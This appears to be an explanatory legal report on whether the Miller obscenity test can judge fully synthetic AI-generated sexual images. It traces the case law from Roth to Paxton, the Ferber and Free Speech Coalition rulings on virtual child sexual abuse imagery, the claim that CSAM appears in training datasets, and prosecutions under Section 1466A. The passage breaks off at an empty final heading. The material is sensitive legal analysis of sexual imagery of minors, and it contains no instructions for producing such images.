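# Can the Miller obscenity test judge AI-generated sexual images that involve no human performer?

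## What is the Miller test, and which AI images does it have to judge?

In American law, obscenity is the narrow class of sexual material that governments may ban outright. Courts identify it with the Miller test, a three-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about printed brochures. Software can now turn a typed sentence into an explicit, photorealistic picture of a person who has never existed, and it is unclear how well the test works for such pictures.

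The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," and speech here includes pictures. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornography websites, the US Supreme Court restated how courts apply this protection. A law that targets speech for its content is presumptively unconstitutional and survives only if it is the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling state interest, a standard that almost no law meets. A few historic categories of speech, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and incitement, lack this protection, and a legislature needs only a conceivable rational reason to ban them.

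A state can make it a crime to sell an obscene picture, but adults have a constitutional right to look at one that is merely explicit. David Hudson, who wrote the obscenity entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University, describes obscenity as a narrow category within pornography and says the Constitution protects most of the rest, at least for adults.

### From Roth to Miller

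Judges punished obscene publications long before they had a workable definition of obscenity. Some American courts adopted the test from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), which let a judge condemn a whole book because isolated passages might corrupt the most impressionable readers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Roth sold books, photographs and magazines in New York, and a jury had convicted him of mailing an obscene book and obscene advertising. The Court upheld his conviction and held, in its first direct ruling on the question, that obscenity is not protected speech.

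Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, added that "sex and obscenity are not synonymous." He defined material as obscene when, taken as a whole and judged by present-day community standards, its dominant theme appeals to the average person's prurient interest. The California statute later at issue in *Miller* defined "prurient interest" as "a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex, or excretion," so ordinary sexual desire does not count.

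*Roth* left some doubt about whether a prurient book with a little merit could be obscene. The test case was *Fanny Hill*, John Cleland's novel of about 1750. Massachusetts brought proceedings against the book itself, and professors of English testified to its literary and historical worth. The state's highest court accepted that the novel might have some minimal literary value but declared it obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). Brennan, now writing for only three justices, required three elements: prurient appeal, patent offensiveness by community standards, and a finding that the material is "utterly without redeeming social value." Each element had to be met independently, so a book with even a little social value was not obscene, however prurient it was.

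That formula required prosecutors to prove a negative, and a majority of the Court never adopted it. For several years, the justices summarily reversed obscenity convictions whenever five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the material was protected. They disposed of thirty-one cases this way.

*Miller* ended the practice. The defendant had mass-mailed brochures advertising illustrated sex books and a film. One envelope went to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police. A jury convicted the defendant of a misdemeanor. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, set out a new test, the first since *Roth* to win a majority. He sent the case back to California under that test without deciding whether the brochures were obscene.

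### The three parts, and who decides them

Under the Miller test, a work is obscene only if all of the following are true:

1. The average person, applying "contemporary community standards," would conclude that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

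A defendant therefore needs to win on only one part of the test. A picture that everyone in town finds prurient and grossly offensive can still be lawful if it has serious artistic value.

Burger gave examples of what a state could list as patently offensive, starting with "ultimate sexual acts, normal or perverted, actual or simulated." He limited the offense to "hard core" conduct, and reasoned that a statute naming the conduct would give dealers fair notice of what they could not sell. He also eased the burden that *Memoirs* had placed on prosecutors, who now have to show only that a work lacks serious value, not that it is worthless. In a footnote he repeated the Court's earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf will not redeem an otherwise obscene book.

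None of the three parts requires a performer. *Fanny Hill* was a novel, the brochures in *Miller* included drawings, and Burger's examples included simulated acts and written descriptions. The test depends on the content of the work and how people regard it, so it can at least reach a picture that nobody posed for, even if juries have trouble applying its wording.

Jurors decide prurient appeal and patent offensiveness as questions of fact, using what they know of their community. Burger thought the country "simply too big and too diverse" for a single national standard, and he accepted that two juries might disagree about the same material. The judge at the *Miller* trial told jurors to apply California's standards. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal juries also decide these two questions by community standards, and that a state legislature cannot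 declare what those standards are.

Courts judge serious value differently from the other two parts of the test, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not settle this until *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), fourteen years after *Miller*. In July 1983, detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from two adult bookstore attendants. The trial courts told both juries to judge obscenity, including value, by the views of ordinary adults across Illinois. The Supreme Court held that applying this standard to value was unconstitutional. Justice Byron White reasoned that an idea does not need majority approval to merit protection, and that a work's value does not vary from town to town with its local popularity. Jurors must instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the material as a whole. White added that a reasonable person might find such value even if only a minority of the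 population does.

The jury still decides whether a work has value, but it has to set local opinion aside. Instead of freeing the two attendants, the Court sent their cases back so that Illinois judges could decide whether the bad instruction had made any difference. It told them to let the convictions stand if no rational juror could have found value in the magazines.

The trial judge instructs the jury on the law, and appeal courts may independently review the constitutional question when necessary. Burger considered this power adequate protection for free speech, a view that relies heavily on appeal judges being willing to look at the material.

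The test remains current law. In *Paxton*, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, set out all three parts as the definition of speech that is obscene to the public at large. The case concerned a 2023 Texas statute that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the sites' content is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the statute without having to rule on whether any particular picture was obscene for adults, so its restatement of the test gives little guidance on hard cases. Thomas also repeated an older principle that the basics of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears, and used it to extend age checks from shops to websites. The same principle suggests that a picture neither gains nor loses protection simply because an AI model made it.

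### How a model makes a picture

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train one common type, the diffusion model, by adding random visual noise to a very large collection of captioned images and having the model predict the noise they added. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and uses the model to remove a little at a time, while the prompt steers each step toward an image that fits the words. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different. The trained model stores a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than a collection of photographs. Real people posed for many of the training images, but none of them performed the scene in the new one. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reported in early 2024 that people routinely mistook explicit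 output for real photographs.

Such a model can run in a company's data center or on a computer at home. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a service, which a third party manages and customers reach through an app or website, from a tool, which users install and configure themselves. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor prompts and block pictures before the customer sees them. According to *World Simulator* (2026), a paper on an art project about AI video and queer erotica, the big commercial video generators Sora, Runway and Veo prevent nudity and sexual acts altogether. Anyone who wants explicit material has to find a more permissive host or use an open-weight model, whose weights the public can download.

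Once people download a model, its developer cannot see what they do with it. The model can run on consumer hardware, as Pfefferkorn notes, and users can add small files that specialize it in a particular subject, pose or style. Terms of use often prohibit pornography, but nobody can thoroughly enforce them on users' own computers.

### Which images are left for the Miller test

The law that applies to an AI sexual image depends first on whether a real person is in it.

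A sexual image of a real child is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is unlawful whether or not it is obscene, a rule that goes back to *New York v. Ferber* (1982). An AI picture that puts an identifiable child's face on another body can also count as CSAM. In such cases, prosecutors don't need to ask a jury about prurience or artistic merit.

If the image shows an identifiable adult, the main issue is consent. People make these images by swapping a face into existing footage or by using a model to remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to distribute them without the subject's consent, and many state laws go further or differ in detail. These images, too, can be illegal without being obscene.

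That leaves fully synthetic images, in which nobody is real. No child is abused in front of a camera and no adult is shown without consent, so a government that wants to ban such an image for everyone has to rely on obscenity. This category includes pictures of invented children. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the First Amendment protects those pictures unless they are obscene, and Congress responded with Section 1466A, a statute on obscene images of minors under which the minor need not exist. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeal over images that the government says a man made with the model Stable Diffusion, arose partly under that statute. This report covers fully synthetic images because whether they can be banned for everyone depends on the Miller test alone.

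It is not always clear whether an AI image shows an identifiable person. Mai and colleagues point out that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be for a person to count as identifiable. They describe a study of six synthetic face recognition systems in which a similarity score matched generated faces to real faces in the training data for every dataset. When people reviewed the matches, they found some to be false and disagreed about others. A model can therefore produce a face that its user believes is invented but that someone else recognizes.

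*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the Miller test will catch very few of the AI images it clearly has to judge. On this view, many sexual images do not meet the prurient-interest part of the test, because people make them to experiment, to parody, to probe a model or for novelty, and not for sexual gratification. That may well describe a lot of what people generate, but the argument is about motive, so it hardly applies to a picture that somebody sells as pornography.

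### Three imaginary pictures

Results under the Miller test depend heavily on the facts, so the three imaginary pictures below serve as fixed examples. They show only invented adults, none of whom resembles an identifiable person.

Image A is photorealistic and explicit. Its maker produced it on a hosted service that allows such material, and sells it to subscribers in every state. Of the three images, it is closest to the trade Burger had in mind in *Miller*, where he separated the exchange of ideas from the public portrayal of hard-core conduct "for its own sake, and for the ensuing commercial gain." But Burger's sellers chose which towns to mail to, while a national subscription website reaches all of them at once.

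Image B is also explicit, but it belongs to a gallery series about how models learn bodies, and the artist shows it alongside the prompts and a written text. Real artists are exploring similar themes. *World Simulator* addresses the irony that systems supposed to simulate the human world contain no knowledge of sex. The case could depend on whether Image B is a complete work or part of a larger one that includes the rest of the series and the text, because prurient appeal and value are both judged on the work as a whole.

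Image C is the same picture as Image A, but its maker generated it with a model on a home computer and has never shared it. Because the content is identical, any difference in how the law treats the two images has to come from what their makers did with them. Those actions could affect the judgment of an image's value as well as the choice of criminal charge. In *Memoirs*, Brennan thought that a seller who marketed a book purely for its prurient appeal might in effect concede that it had no other value, but the maker of Image C has not marketed anything.

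## Why may an obscene image be banned if nobody was harmed in making it?

A state can prosecute the maker of Image A for selling it if it is obscene, even though the maker photographed nobody. American law has two separate grounds for banning sexual images. Governments may ban sexual images of real children because making and circulating those images injures the children. They may ban obscenity because of what legislators think it does to viewers and their community, and that reasoning applies however the image was made.

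### Harm to the child

Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookseller, sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys engaged in sexual conduct. Prosecutors charged him under two New York laws, only one of which required proof that the films were obscene. According to the edited opinion in Pressbooks' *Unprotected Categories*, the jury acquitted him on the obscenity charges and convicted him on the others. New York's highest court then reversed the convictions, partly because the law he was convicted under could also apply to medical and educational books.

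The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the prosecutors in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Justice Byron White wrote that sexual images of children need a separate test from the one in *Miller*, and the Seventh Circuit set out his reasons in *Anderegg*. The films are a permanent record of the children's participation, so circulating them adds to the injury. Selling them gives producers a financial motive to abuse more children. White also thought that such performances had very little value. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor went further in a concurrence, stressing that New York did not have to exempt even works of serious value, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York v. Ferber* recounts. That makes sense if the point of the law is to protect the child, who suffers the same injury whether or not the film has serious value.

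White's main reasons in *Ferber* assume that a real child took part. He suggested that a director who needed such a scene for artistic reasons could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it. An image model that invents a person only simulates the scene, so *Ferber* gives a state no ground for banning the result. The Court's later decision in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which let states punish people for keeping CSAM at home, also relied on protecting the children in the pictures.

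### Harm to the community

The Court explained the other ground in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), decided the same day as *Miller*. Two Atlanta cinemas showed sexual films behind a plain entrance, with a sign on the door saying customers had to be 21. The local prosecutor asked a court to stop them showing two of the films. Nobody produced evidence that a minor had ever got in. The trial judge assumed the films were obscene but dismissed the case, reasoning that a cinema may show such films if it warns the public and takes reasonable steps to keep minors out. Georgia's highest court disagreed.

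Chief Justice Burger, writing for the same five justices as in *Miller*, rejected the idea that an obscene film gains constitutional protection because only consenting adults watch it. He agreed that shielding minors and unwilling viewers was important, but wrote that the Court had never treated these as the only legitimate interests. He added the public's interest in "the quality of life and the total community environment," the tone of commerce in city centers and possibly public safety. He also quoted the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, who accepted that a man may read an obscene book in his own room but objected to a market in such books because he thought it would change the world for everyone else.

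Burger conceded that nobody had conclusively proved a connection between obscene material and antisocial behavior. For an "arguable correlation" with crime, he cited the minority report of a federal commission on pornography. The commission's majority had found no good evidence that pornography causes crime and recommended in 1970 that governments stop banning its sale to consenting adults. Burger argued that legislatures constantly act on assumptions they cannot prove, for example when they protect parks or regulate the sale of securities. He added that most people believe good books improve character, so a legislature may assume that trade in obscene books degrades it.

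The comparison with good books cannot justify much by itself, because a government that believes bad political books degrade their readers still may not ban them. Burger's argument works only for speech that has already lost its constitutional protection, as he acknowledged by making an exception for laws that plainly impinge on constitutional rights. Under *Roth*, which borrowed its wording from an older case, obscenity lacks protection because it has so little value as a step to truth that the "social interest in order and morality" outweighs it. The argument for a ban therefore rests mainly on a moral judgment about the material, with evidence of harm as secondary support.

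Burger also listed activities that states ban even when everyone involved consents, including duels, bare-knuckle prize fights and prostitution. He quoted the writer Irving Kristol, who thought legislators had abolished bearbaiting partly out of compassion for the animals but mainly because it brutalized the spectators. These comparisons are weaker for a fully synthetic image, because duelists can die and bears suffer, while the only harm alleged from the image is to its viewers.

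The Court had already relied on that claim alone in another case it decided that day, *Kaplan v. California* (1973). A jury convicted Murray Kaplan, who ran a Los Angeles bookstore, of a misdemeanor for selling an undercover officer a novel that had no pictures and consisted almost entirely of descriptions of sex.

Burger wrote that the case "squarely" raised the question of whether words alone can be obscene, and answered that they can because *Roth* had drawn no distinction between media. He acknowledged that books have a special place in American law, but thought this book could still encourage antisocial behavior, especially among young people, since readers pass books from hand to hand. The Court agreed with the California judges that the First Amendment did not protect the book, but told them to reconsider the conviction under the new *Miller* test. Kaplan lost again, and in *Kaplan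 v. California* (1974) the Court declined to hear a further appeal over three dissents.

*Kaplan* confirms that obscenity does not require a performer, although Burger noted that the Court had held books obscene in only one earlier case since *Roth*, and most of the books in that case had illustrations.

The interests in *Paris Adult Theatre* apply unevenly to the three imaginary images. Image A reaches subscribers through their phones, so it has little effect on the tone of a city center. If the site checks ages, few minors or unwilling adults should see it. That leaves its effect on the subscribers and, through them, on other people. Image B hangs in a gallery, where visitors can be warned, and Burger assumed that the material had no serious value. Image C is close to Bickel's example of a man reading in his room, because its maker neither bought it nor offered it to anyone.

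### Why Congress could not ban all virtual CSAM

In 1996, Congress tried to ban virtual CSAM on the same terms as CSAM. The Child Pornography Prevention Act covered any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This wording also covered films in which young-looking adults played teenagers. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a challenge brought by an adult-entertainment trade association and others, the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" provision and another about how sellers advertise such images.

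Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that neither ground for banning sexual images justified the law. It failed as an obscenity law because prosecutors did not have to prove any part of the Miller test. Someone who owned an acclaimed film could face severe punishment for a single explicit scene, regardless of the merit of the whole film. The law also failed under *Ferber* because virtual CSAM, in Kennedy's words, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production."

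That left the government with arguments about indirect harm, of which it had four.

The government argued that adults could use virtual CSAM to seduce children. Kennedy replied that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because children might get hold of it. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged in *Anderegg* that abusers often use obscene images to groom children. But a legislature can punish the person who shows the image to a child, and prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with doing that.

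The government also argued that the images whet pedophiles' appetites and encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy answered that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, and that the government had shown only a remote connection. He left open whether a "significantly stronger, more direct" connection would be enough. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit judges reviewed some of the research themselves and called it inconclusive. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which studies federal punishments, found in 2021 that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside that offense. But its 2012 report concluded from the research of the time that viewing CSAM does not cause people to commit sex offenses in the absence of other risk factors. Both findings concern convicted offenders, and mostly images of real children, so they cannot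 show how synthetic images affect people who would otherwise have committed no offense.

The government argued that it had to ban virtual images to eliminate the trade in real ones. Kennedy found this implausible. If the two were interchangeable, he reasoned, producers would switch to legal virtual images rather than risk prison for abusing a child. Better image models should strengthen his point, since the substitutes are now much more convincing. But his argument is speculative. It assumes that buyers don't care whether the abuse was real, and some may care a great deal.

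Finally, the government said it could not easily prosecute people for real images if experts could not tell them from virtual ones. Kennedy replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. This reply has held up less well than his others. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in 2002, but warned that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a real child was involved. If so, he thought, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful images. In his *Anderegg* concurrence, Judge John Lee wrote that, according to some experts, that day may have arrived. He cited the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which says that even images of invented children take up investigators' time and hinder the search for real victims.

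This last problem matters much less for adults. It is legal to photograph consenting adults having sex, so investigators do not usually need to know whether the people in Images A, B and C exist. A government therefore cannot use the same argument to justify banning those pictures.

The government repeated all four arguments in *Anderegg*. The Seventh Circuit held that it had to reject them because a Supreme Court decision still bound it, despite changes in technology.

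*Free Speech Coalition* did not weaken obscenity law. Kennedy listed obscenity among the unprotected categories of speech and objected that Congress had restricted speech outside them. His replies to the government also depended on the images being lawful, so they have much less force against images that meet the Miller test.

As a result, the law treats almost the same evidence in opposite ways. The Court required a strong and direct connection when the government said that virtual CSAM leads to abuse, but accepted a connection that "does or might exist" when Georgia said that obscene films lead to antisocial behavior. Because a picture's legal category determines how much proof of harm the government needs, a jury's decision about whether the picture is obscene matters a great deal.

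### Is public morality a good enough reason?

Burger tried to keep obscenity law from looking like mere enforcement of morals. In *Paris Adult Theatre*, he described the view that trade in obscene material tends to injure the community as a "morally neutral judgment." Critics remain unconvinced. Justice Brennan, who had written *Roth*, dissented and concluded that governments should not ban obscenity for willing adults.

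The critics gained a new argument thirty years later. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that made sex between two people of the same sex a crime. Kennedy's opinion adopted the view that a state may not prohibit a practice just because the majority has traditionally considered it immoral. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, warned that states could no longer defend their other morals laws, including obscenity laws.

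A federal trial judge in Pittsburgh soon applied the argument to obscenity law, as Scalia had predicted. The government had charged Extreme Associates, a California company that made violent pornography with adult performers, and its owners with distributing obscene videos by mail and over the internet. Judge Gary Lancaster dismissed the charges in January 2005 in *United States v. Extreme Associates*. He reasoned that a complete ban on distribution burdens the right to possess obscene material at home, which *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) recognized, so the government needed a compelling reason for the ban. He held that after *Lawrence*, public morality could not be that reason. He also found that the government could protect minors and unwilling adults, which was still a valid interest, without stopping willing adults from buying the videos.

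The Third Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, reversed Lancaster in December 2005. The Supreme Court had upheld the federal distribution laws several times after *Stanley*, and the appeals judges held that only the Supreme Court could decide that *Lawrence* had undermined those decisions. They did not say that Lancaster was wrong about morality. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the owners pleaded guilty in 2009.

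So no higher court has fully answered the question that Lancaster raised. If injury to the community means more crime, the claim is factual, and Burger admitted that nobody had proved it. If it means a coarser society, it closely resembles the moral disapproval that the Court found insufficient in *Lawrence*. A defender of obscenity law can reply that *Lawrence* was about private relationships, and that Kennedy expressly set aside public conduct and prostitution. That distinction helps the government against Image A, which somebody sells, but helps it little against Image C.

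The maker of Image A would have a somewhat better moral case than Extreme Associates had, because no performer's treatment could trouble a judge, but probably not a better legal one. The Supreme Court now treats obscenity as unprotected because it has historically been unprotected, as the Court's restatement in *Paxton* shows, and a rule based on history does not require fresh proof of harm.

The history is in dispute. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Paris Adult Theatre*, said he could find no colonial laws that excluded obscenity from the freedom of speech, and concluded that judges and legislators had invented the exception. Adam Candeub, a law professor and general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, offers a different explanation in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (2026), which he wrote in his own name for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative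 think tank. He thinks early America had no obscenity laws because it had hardly any obscenity, since presses were expensive and importers brought in few such books. Once printing became cheap, obscenity law soon followed. Pennsylvania judges upheld a conviction over an obscene painting in 1815, and Massachusetts judges upheld one over *Fanny Hill* in 1821. Congress banned obscene imports in 1842 and later extended its rules to the mail and radio.

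Candeub says legislatures kept pace with each new technology until the internet, when the Supreme Court began striking down their laws. He regards the result as a disaster, writing that a society flooded with obscenity will be "less open to marriage and more debased ..." He thinks the Miller test is good enough for hard-core pornography online, and that prosecutors in conservative communities could still win convictions.

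Candeub's argument does not depend on performers either, since he is concerned with what pornography does to the people who watch it and with how cheap and private it has become. Image models make it cheaper and more private still, because a user no longer needs a producer. Anyone who accepts his reasoning about smartphones therefore has a reason to apply it to Image A.

The paper shows that legislatures claimed this power early and often, but it says far less about whether pornography has made Americans less likely to marry, or whether prosecutions would help. The history also includes embarrassing results, several of which Candeub mentions. Authorities used the old *Hicklin* test against James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy*, and the Comstock Act of 1873 covered information about contraception as well as obscene books.

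In *Does Obscenity Cause Moral Harm?* (2005), Andrew Koppelman, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that many liberals are too quick to deny that moral harm is a meaningful idea or to say that it is none of the state's business. He thinks it makes sense to say that a work can damage a person's character, and that some pornography may do so. He still wants to abandon obscenity law, because he thinks law is too crude a tool for preventing such damage.

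Candeub and Koppelman can therefore agree that the harm is real. They disagree about whether prosecutors and juries can identify it, and Koppelman's position is stronger. A judge can see what is in a picture, but not what it will do to a particular viewer's character. Images A and C have identical content, yet one might be a passing experiment while the other feeds a habit. Burger's approach lets a legislature assume the effect, which is legally sufficient but doesn't answer Koppelman's objection.

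Legislatures passed obscenity laws to protect public morals, but prosecutors now seem to use them mostly when they can point to a person who was hurt or to images of children. Candeub quotes a study of obscenity cases since 2015 by Jennifer Kinsley, an Ohio appeals judge, which found that traditional federal prosecutions of producers of adult pornography had nearly disappeared. Federal authorities now use obscenity laws mostly alongside child pornography charges, while state prosecutors increasingly use them against people who make or share explicit images of someone without consent.

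### The people in the training data

The case against banning synthetic images rests on the assumption that nobody was harmed in making them. Nobody is harmed when a user types a prompt, but it is less clear that nobody was harmed in making the model, which was trained on photographs of real people.

In *Virtual Vice*, a student article that urges the Supreme Court to reconsider *Free Speech Coalition* (2002), Wilder (2024) points out that neither of the government's briefs argued that virtual images directly harmed a child. Wilder attributes this to the software of the time, whose output either involved no child or could not be traced to one. Image models have made it harder to tell whether a virtual image directly harmed a child, because their training sets contain millions or billions of photographs that nobody has looked through.

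Judge Lee raised the issue of training data in his *Anderegg* concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined. He quoted Benjamin Sobel's article *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), which cites researchers' finding that a major dataset for training image generators contained "hundreds of CSAM images." David Thiel of Stanford University had reported such a finding in December 2023 about LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B.

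Kennedy had assumed that virtual images would drive real ones off the market. Drawing on Sobel's article, Lee suggested that demand for generated images might instead increase demand for real CSAM, because models can train on it. If so, a state would have the same interest in shrinking the market that the Court accepted in *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, and Lee said the record was too limited to evaluate it.

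To succeed, the argument would need several pieces of evidence that nobody put before the court:

- **That the model had trained on CSAM.** A finding about one dataset does not cover every model, and developers can filter a dataset before they use it. In *Anderegg* the government conceded that the charged images could not be linked to an actual child.
- **That the CSAM affected the output.** Hundreds of images in a set of five billion amount to fewer than one in five million. A model might produce similar pictures without them, by combining what it learned from lawful images.
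- **That demand for the output increases abuse.** *Ferber* relied on the fact that buyers pay producers. A program that scrapes the web by accident pays nobody, and a developer who learns of the material has every reason to delete it.
- **That a ban on the output would help.** Possessing CSAM is already a crime, so the government can prosecute someone who trains a model on it without asking what the model later produced.

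The evidence would be easiest to find where a person deliberately collects CSAM to specialize a model, using the small add-on files that users share. Lee's argument looks sound there, because that person has a reason to seek out more CSAM and others may supply it. The argument would be much harder to extend to everyone who uses a general model whose developer trained it on a badly filtered dataset.

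*Ferber* also relied on the harm that a child suffers when a record of the abuse circulates. If a model reproduced a training photograph closely enough, its output would be a copy of that record, and the child could reasonably object to it. An image of an invented child, assembled from patterns in millions of pictures, is much harder to call a record of anyone's abuse. The children in the training set might still be distressed to know that their images had contributed. *Ferber* doesn't settle whether this is the kind of injury White had in mind, so a court would have to decide.

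For Images A, B and C, the people with a grievance would be adults whose photographs were used to train the model. Some posed for pornography and agreed to a photographer's terms, but not to training a model that might replace them. Others posted ordinary pictures of themselves. Their complaints about consent and payment are serious, but they apply equally to a model that only draws clothed people, and they have nothing to do with whether a particular output is obscene. A ban on obscene images would still let the developer use the same photographs to make pornography that is not quite legally obscene. A law about training data would address the complaints directly.

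Buyers can also lose out. Wilder describes two computer science students who used Stable Diffusion to invent a 19-year-old called Claudia and sold nude pictures of her online. They made about $100 before another user warned people that she was probably not real. The customers paid for pictures of a person who did not exist. That is a reason to require honest labels, but it would apply equally if the pictures had been decent.

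Lee's argument could change the law for synthetic images of invented children, but not for those of invented adults. If the government proved the connection with real abuse, prosecutors could ask courts to treat the images of invented children like CSAM under *Ferber* and *Osborne*, and the Miller test would no longer matter for them.

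## Have courts found images of people who do not exist obscene?

American courts have upheld several obscenity convictions over pictures of people who never existed. In nearly all the recent cases, the pictures were cartoons or comics of invented children. Most of these convictions rest on Section 1466A, which Congress passed in 2003 in response to *Free Speech Coalition*. No appeals court appears to have reviewed a jury's verdict on a picture made by an AI model.

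### What Section 1466A covers

The statute applies to "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting," and its definitions also list computer-generated images, so prosecutors did not need a new law when image models arrived. One subsection makes it a crime to produce, distribute or receive such a picture, or to possess it with intent to distribute. Another covers possession alone.

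Each subsection has two branches. Under the main branch, the picture must be obscene and show a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, which federal law defines with a list of actual or simulated acts. The statute does not define "obscene," so courts apply the Miller test. Under the alternative branch, the picture must be, or appear to be, of a minor engaged in an act from a shorter list, and must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. That branch does not mention obscenity and includes only one part of the Miller test.

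Neither branch requires the minor to exist. Receiving such a picture carries the same penalties as receiving CSAM, which start at five years in prison.

These rules explain why so much of the case law is about invented minors. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity when a child is real, because they can use the CSAM laws. For images of invented adults, they have to use general obscenity laws, which federal prosecutors have largely stopped using against adult pornography, according to Kinsley's study. Prosecutors both need to prove obscenity and have a strong incentive to try only when the images show invented minors. Police may also find these images while searching a computer for CSAM, as they did in the most recent case.

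Image models have given prosecutors another reason to use Section 1466A. In Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, Riana Pfefferkorn recalls predicting in early 2024 that federal prosecutors would start to rely on the statute, which they had seldom used. If a picture looks like a photograph, a prosecutor who brings a CSAM charge may have to prove to a jury that the child is real, which Section 1466A does not require.

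### Four cases before Seaton

Dwight Whorley brought an early appeal. In 2004 he used a public computer at the Virginia Employment Commission, a state agency for jobseekers, to receive twenty Japanese-style cartoons of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A jury convicted him under Section 1466A and under an older law against receiving obscene material. It also convicted him over photographs of real children and over emails that described sexual abuse. The judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

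In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the defendant argued that the government could not punish him for cartoons that depicted no real child. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, noting that Congress had expressly made it irrelevant whether the minor exists and that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether or not the people in it are real. *Free Speech Coalition* did not help Whorley because the law at issue there did not require the material to be obscene. The majority also upheld the convictions over his text emails, consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Kaplan* that words alone can be obscene. Judge Roger Gregory dissented in part and later objected to punishing a man for sharing his fantasies privately with consenting adults. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

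*Whorley* established that a cartoon of an invented child can be obscene. It is weaker evidence of how well juries decide which such pictures are obscene, because the same jurors also had to judge photographs of real abuse.

Christopher Handley's case involved no such photographs. Handley, an Iowa man who collected manga, or Japanese comics, ordered some books from Japan, and postal inspectors intercepted the package in 2006. Prosecutors charged him over drawings in a few of the books. He asked the court to dismiss the charges under Section 1466A, and in *United States v. Handley* (2008) federal trial judge James Gritzner agreed with him about the alternative branch.

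Gritzner reasoned that a picture is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the Miller test, but the alternative branch required only one, a lack of serious value. Many drawings lack serious value but are neither prurient nor patently offensive, and the First Amendment protects them. The government could not defend the branch under *Ferber* either, because the branch applied to pictures of children who did not exist. It also used the phrase "appears to be," which the Supreme Court had rejected in *Free Speech Coalition*.

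Most pictures of a minor engaged in the listed acts are very likely prurient and patently offensive, and a defender of the branch could argue that all of them must be, so Congress did not need to say so. But under *Smith*, a state legislature cannot answer these two questions for the jury, and it is hard to see why Congress should be able to do so by implication.

The Eleventh Circuit, however, refused to strike down the alternative branch in *United States v. Dean* (2011), because the defendant had not shown that it would cover a substantial amount of protected speech. Prosecutors can therefore still use that branch in some places, but the main branch is safer everywhere.

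Gritzner let the charges under the main branch go ahead because they required a jury to find the drawings obscene. No jury decided the question, because Handley pleaded guilty in 2009. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison. The plea shows only that a collector with no CSAM thought a jury would probably find the drawings obscene, though lawyers in later cases have sometimes cited *Handley* as an example of a jury condemning cartoons.

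In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit considered the ban on mere possession. Buie argued that the main branch of the ban was invalid on its face, meaning in general and not just on the facts of his own case. The judges rejected the argument because the ban covered only obscene pictures. They did not have to decide whether it is valid against a person who does nothing more than keep such pictures at home. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit ruled for Anderegg on that issue in August 2026.

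Thomas Arthur ran a website from Texas that published stories about the sexual abuse of children, along with some drawings. A jury convicted him of several obscenity offenses, and the judge sentenced him to forty years. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, like the Fourth, held that Section 1466A does not require a real minor. It upheld most of the convictions but apparently reversed one over a drawing that the judges did not think was obscene. Appeal judges seldom disagree with a jury about such a picture. The reversal suggests that courts can use the Miller test to distinguish one drawing from another even on this subject, at least when judges examine the drawings themselves.

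### Three anime images in Arkansas

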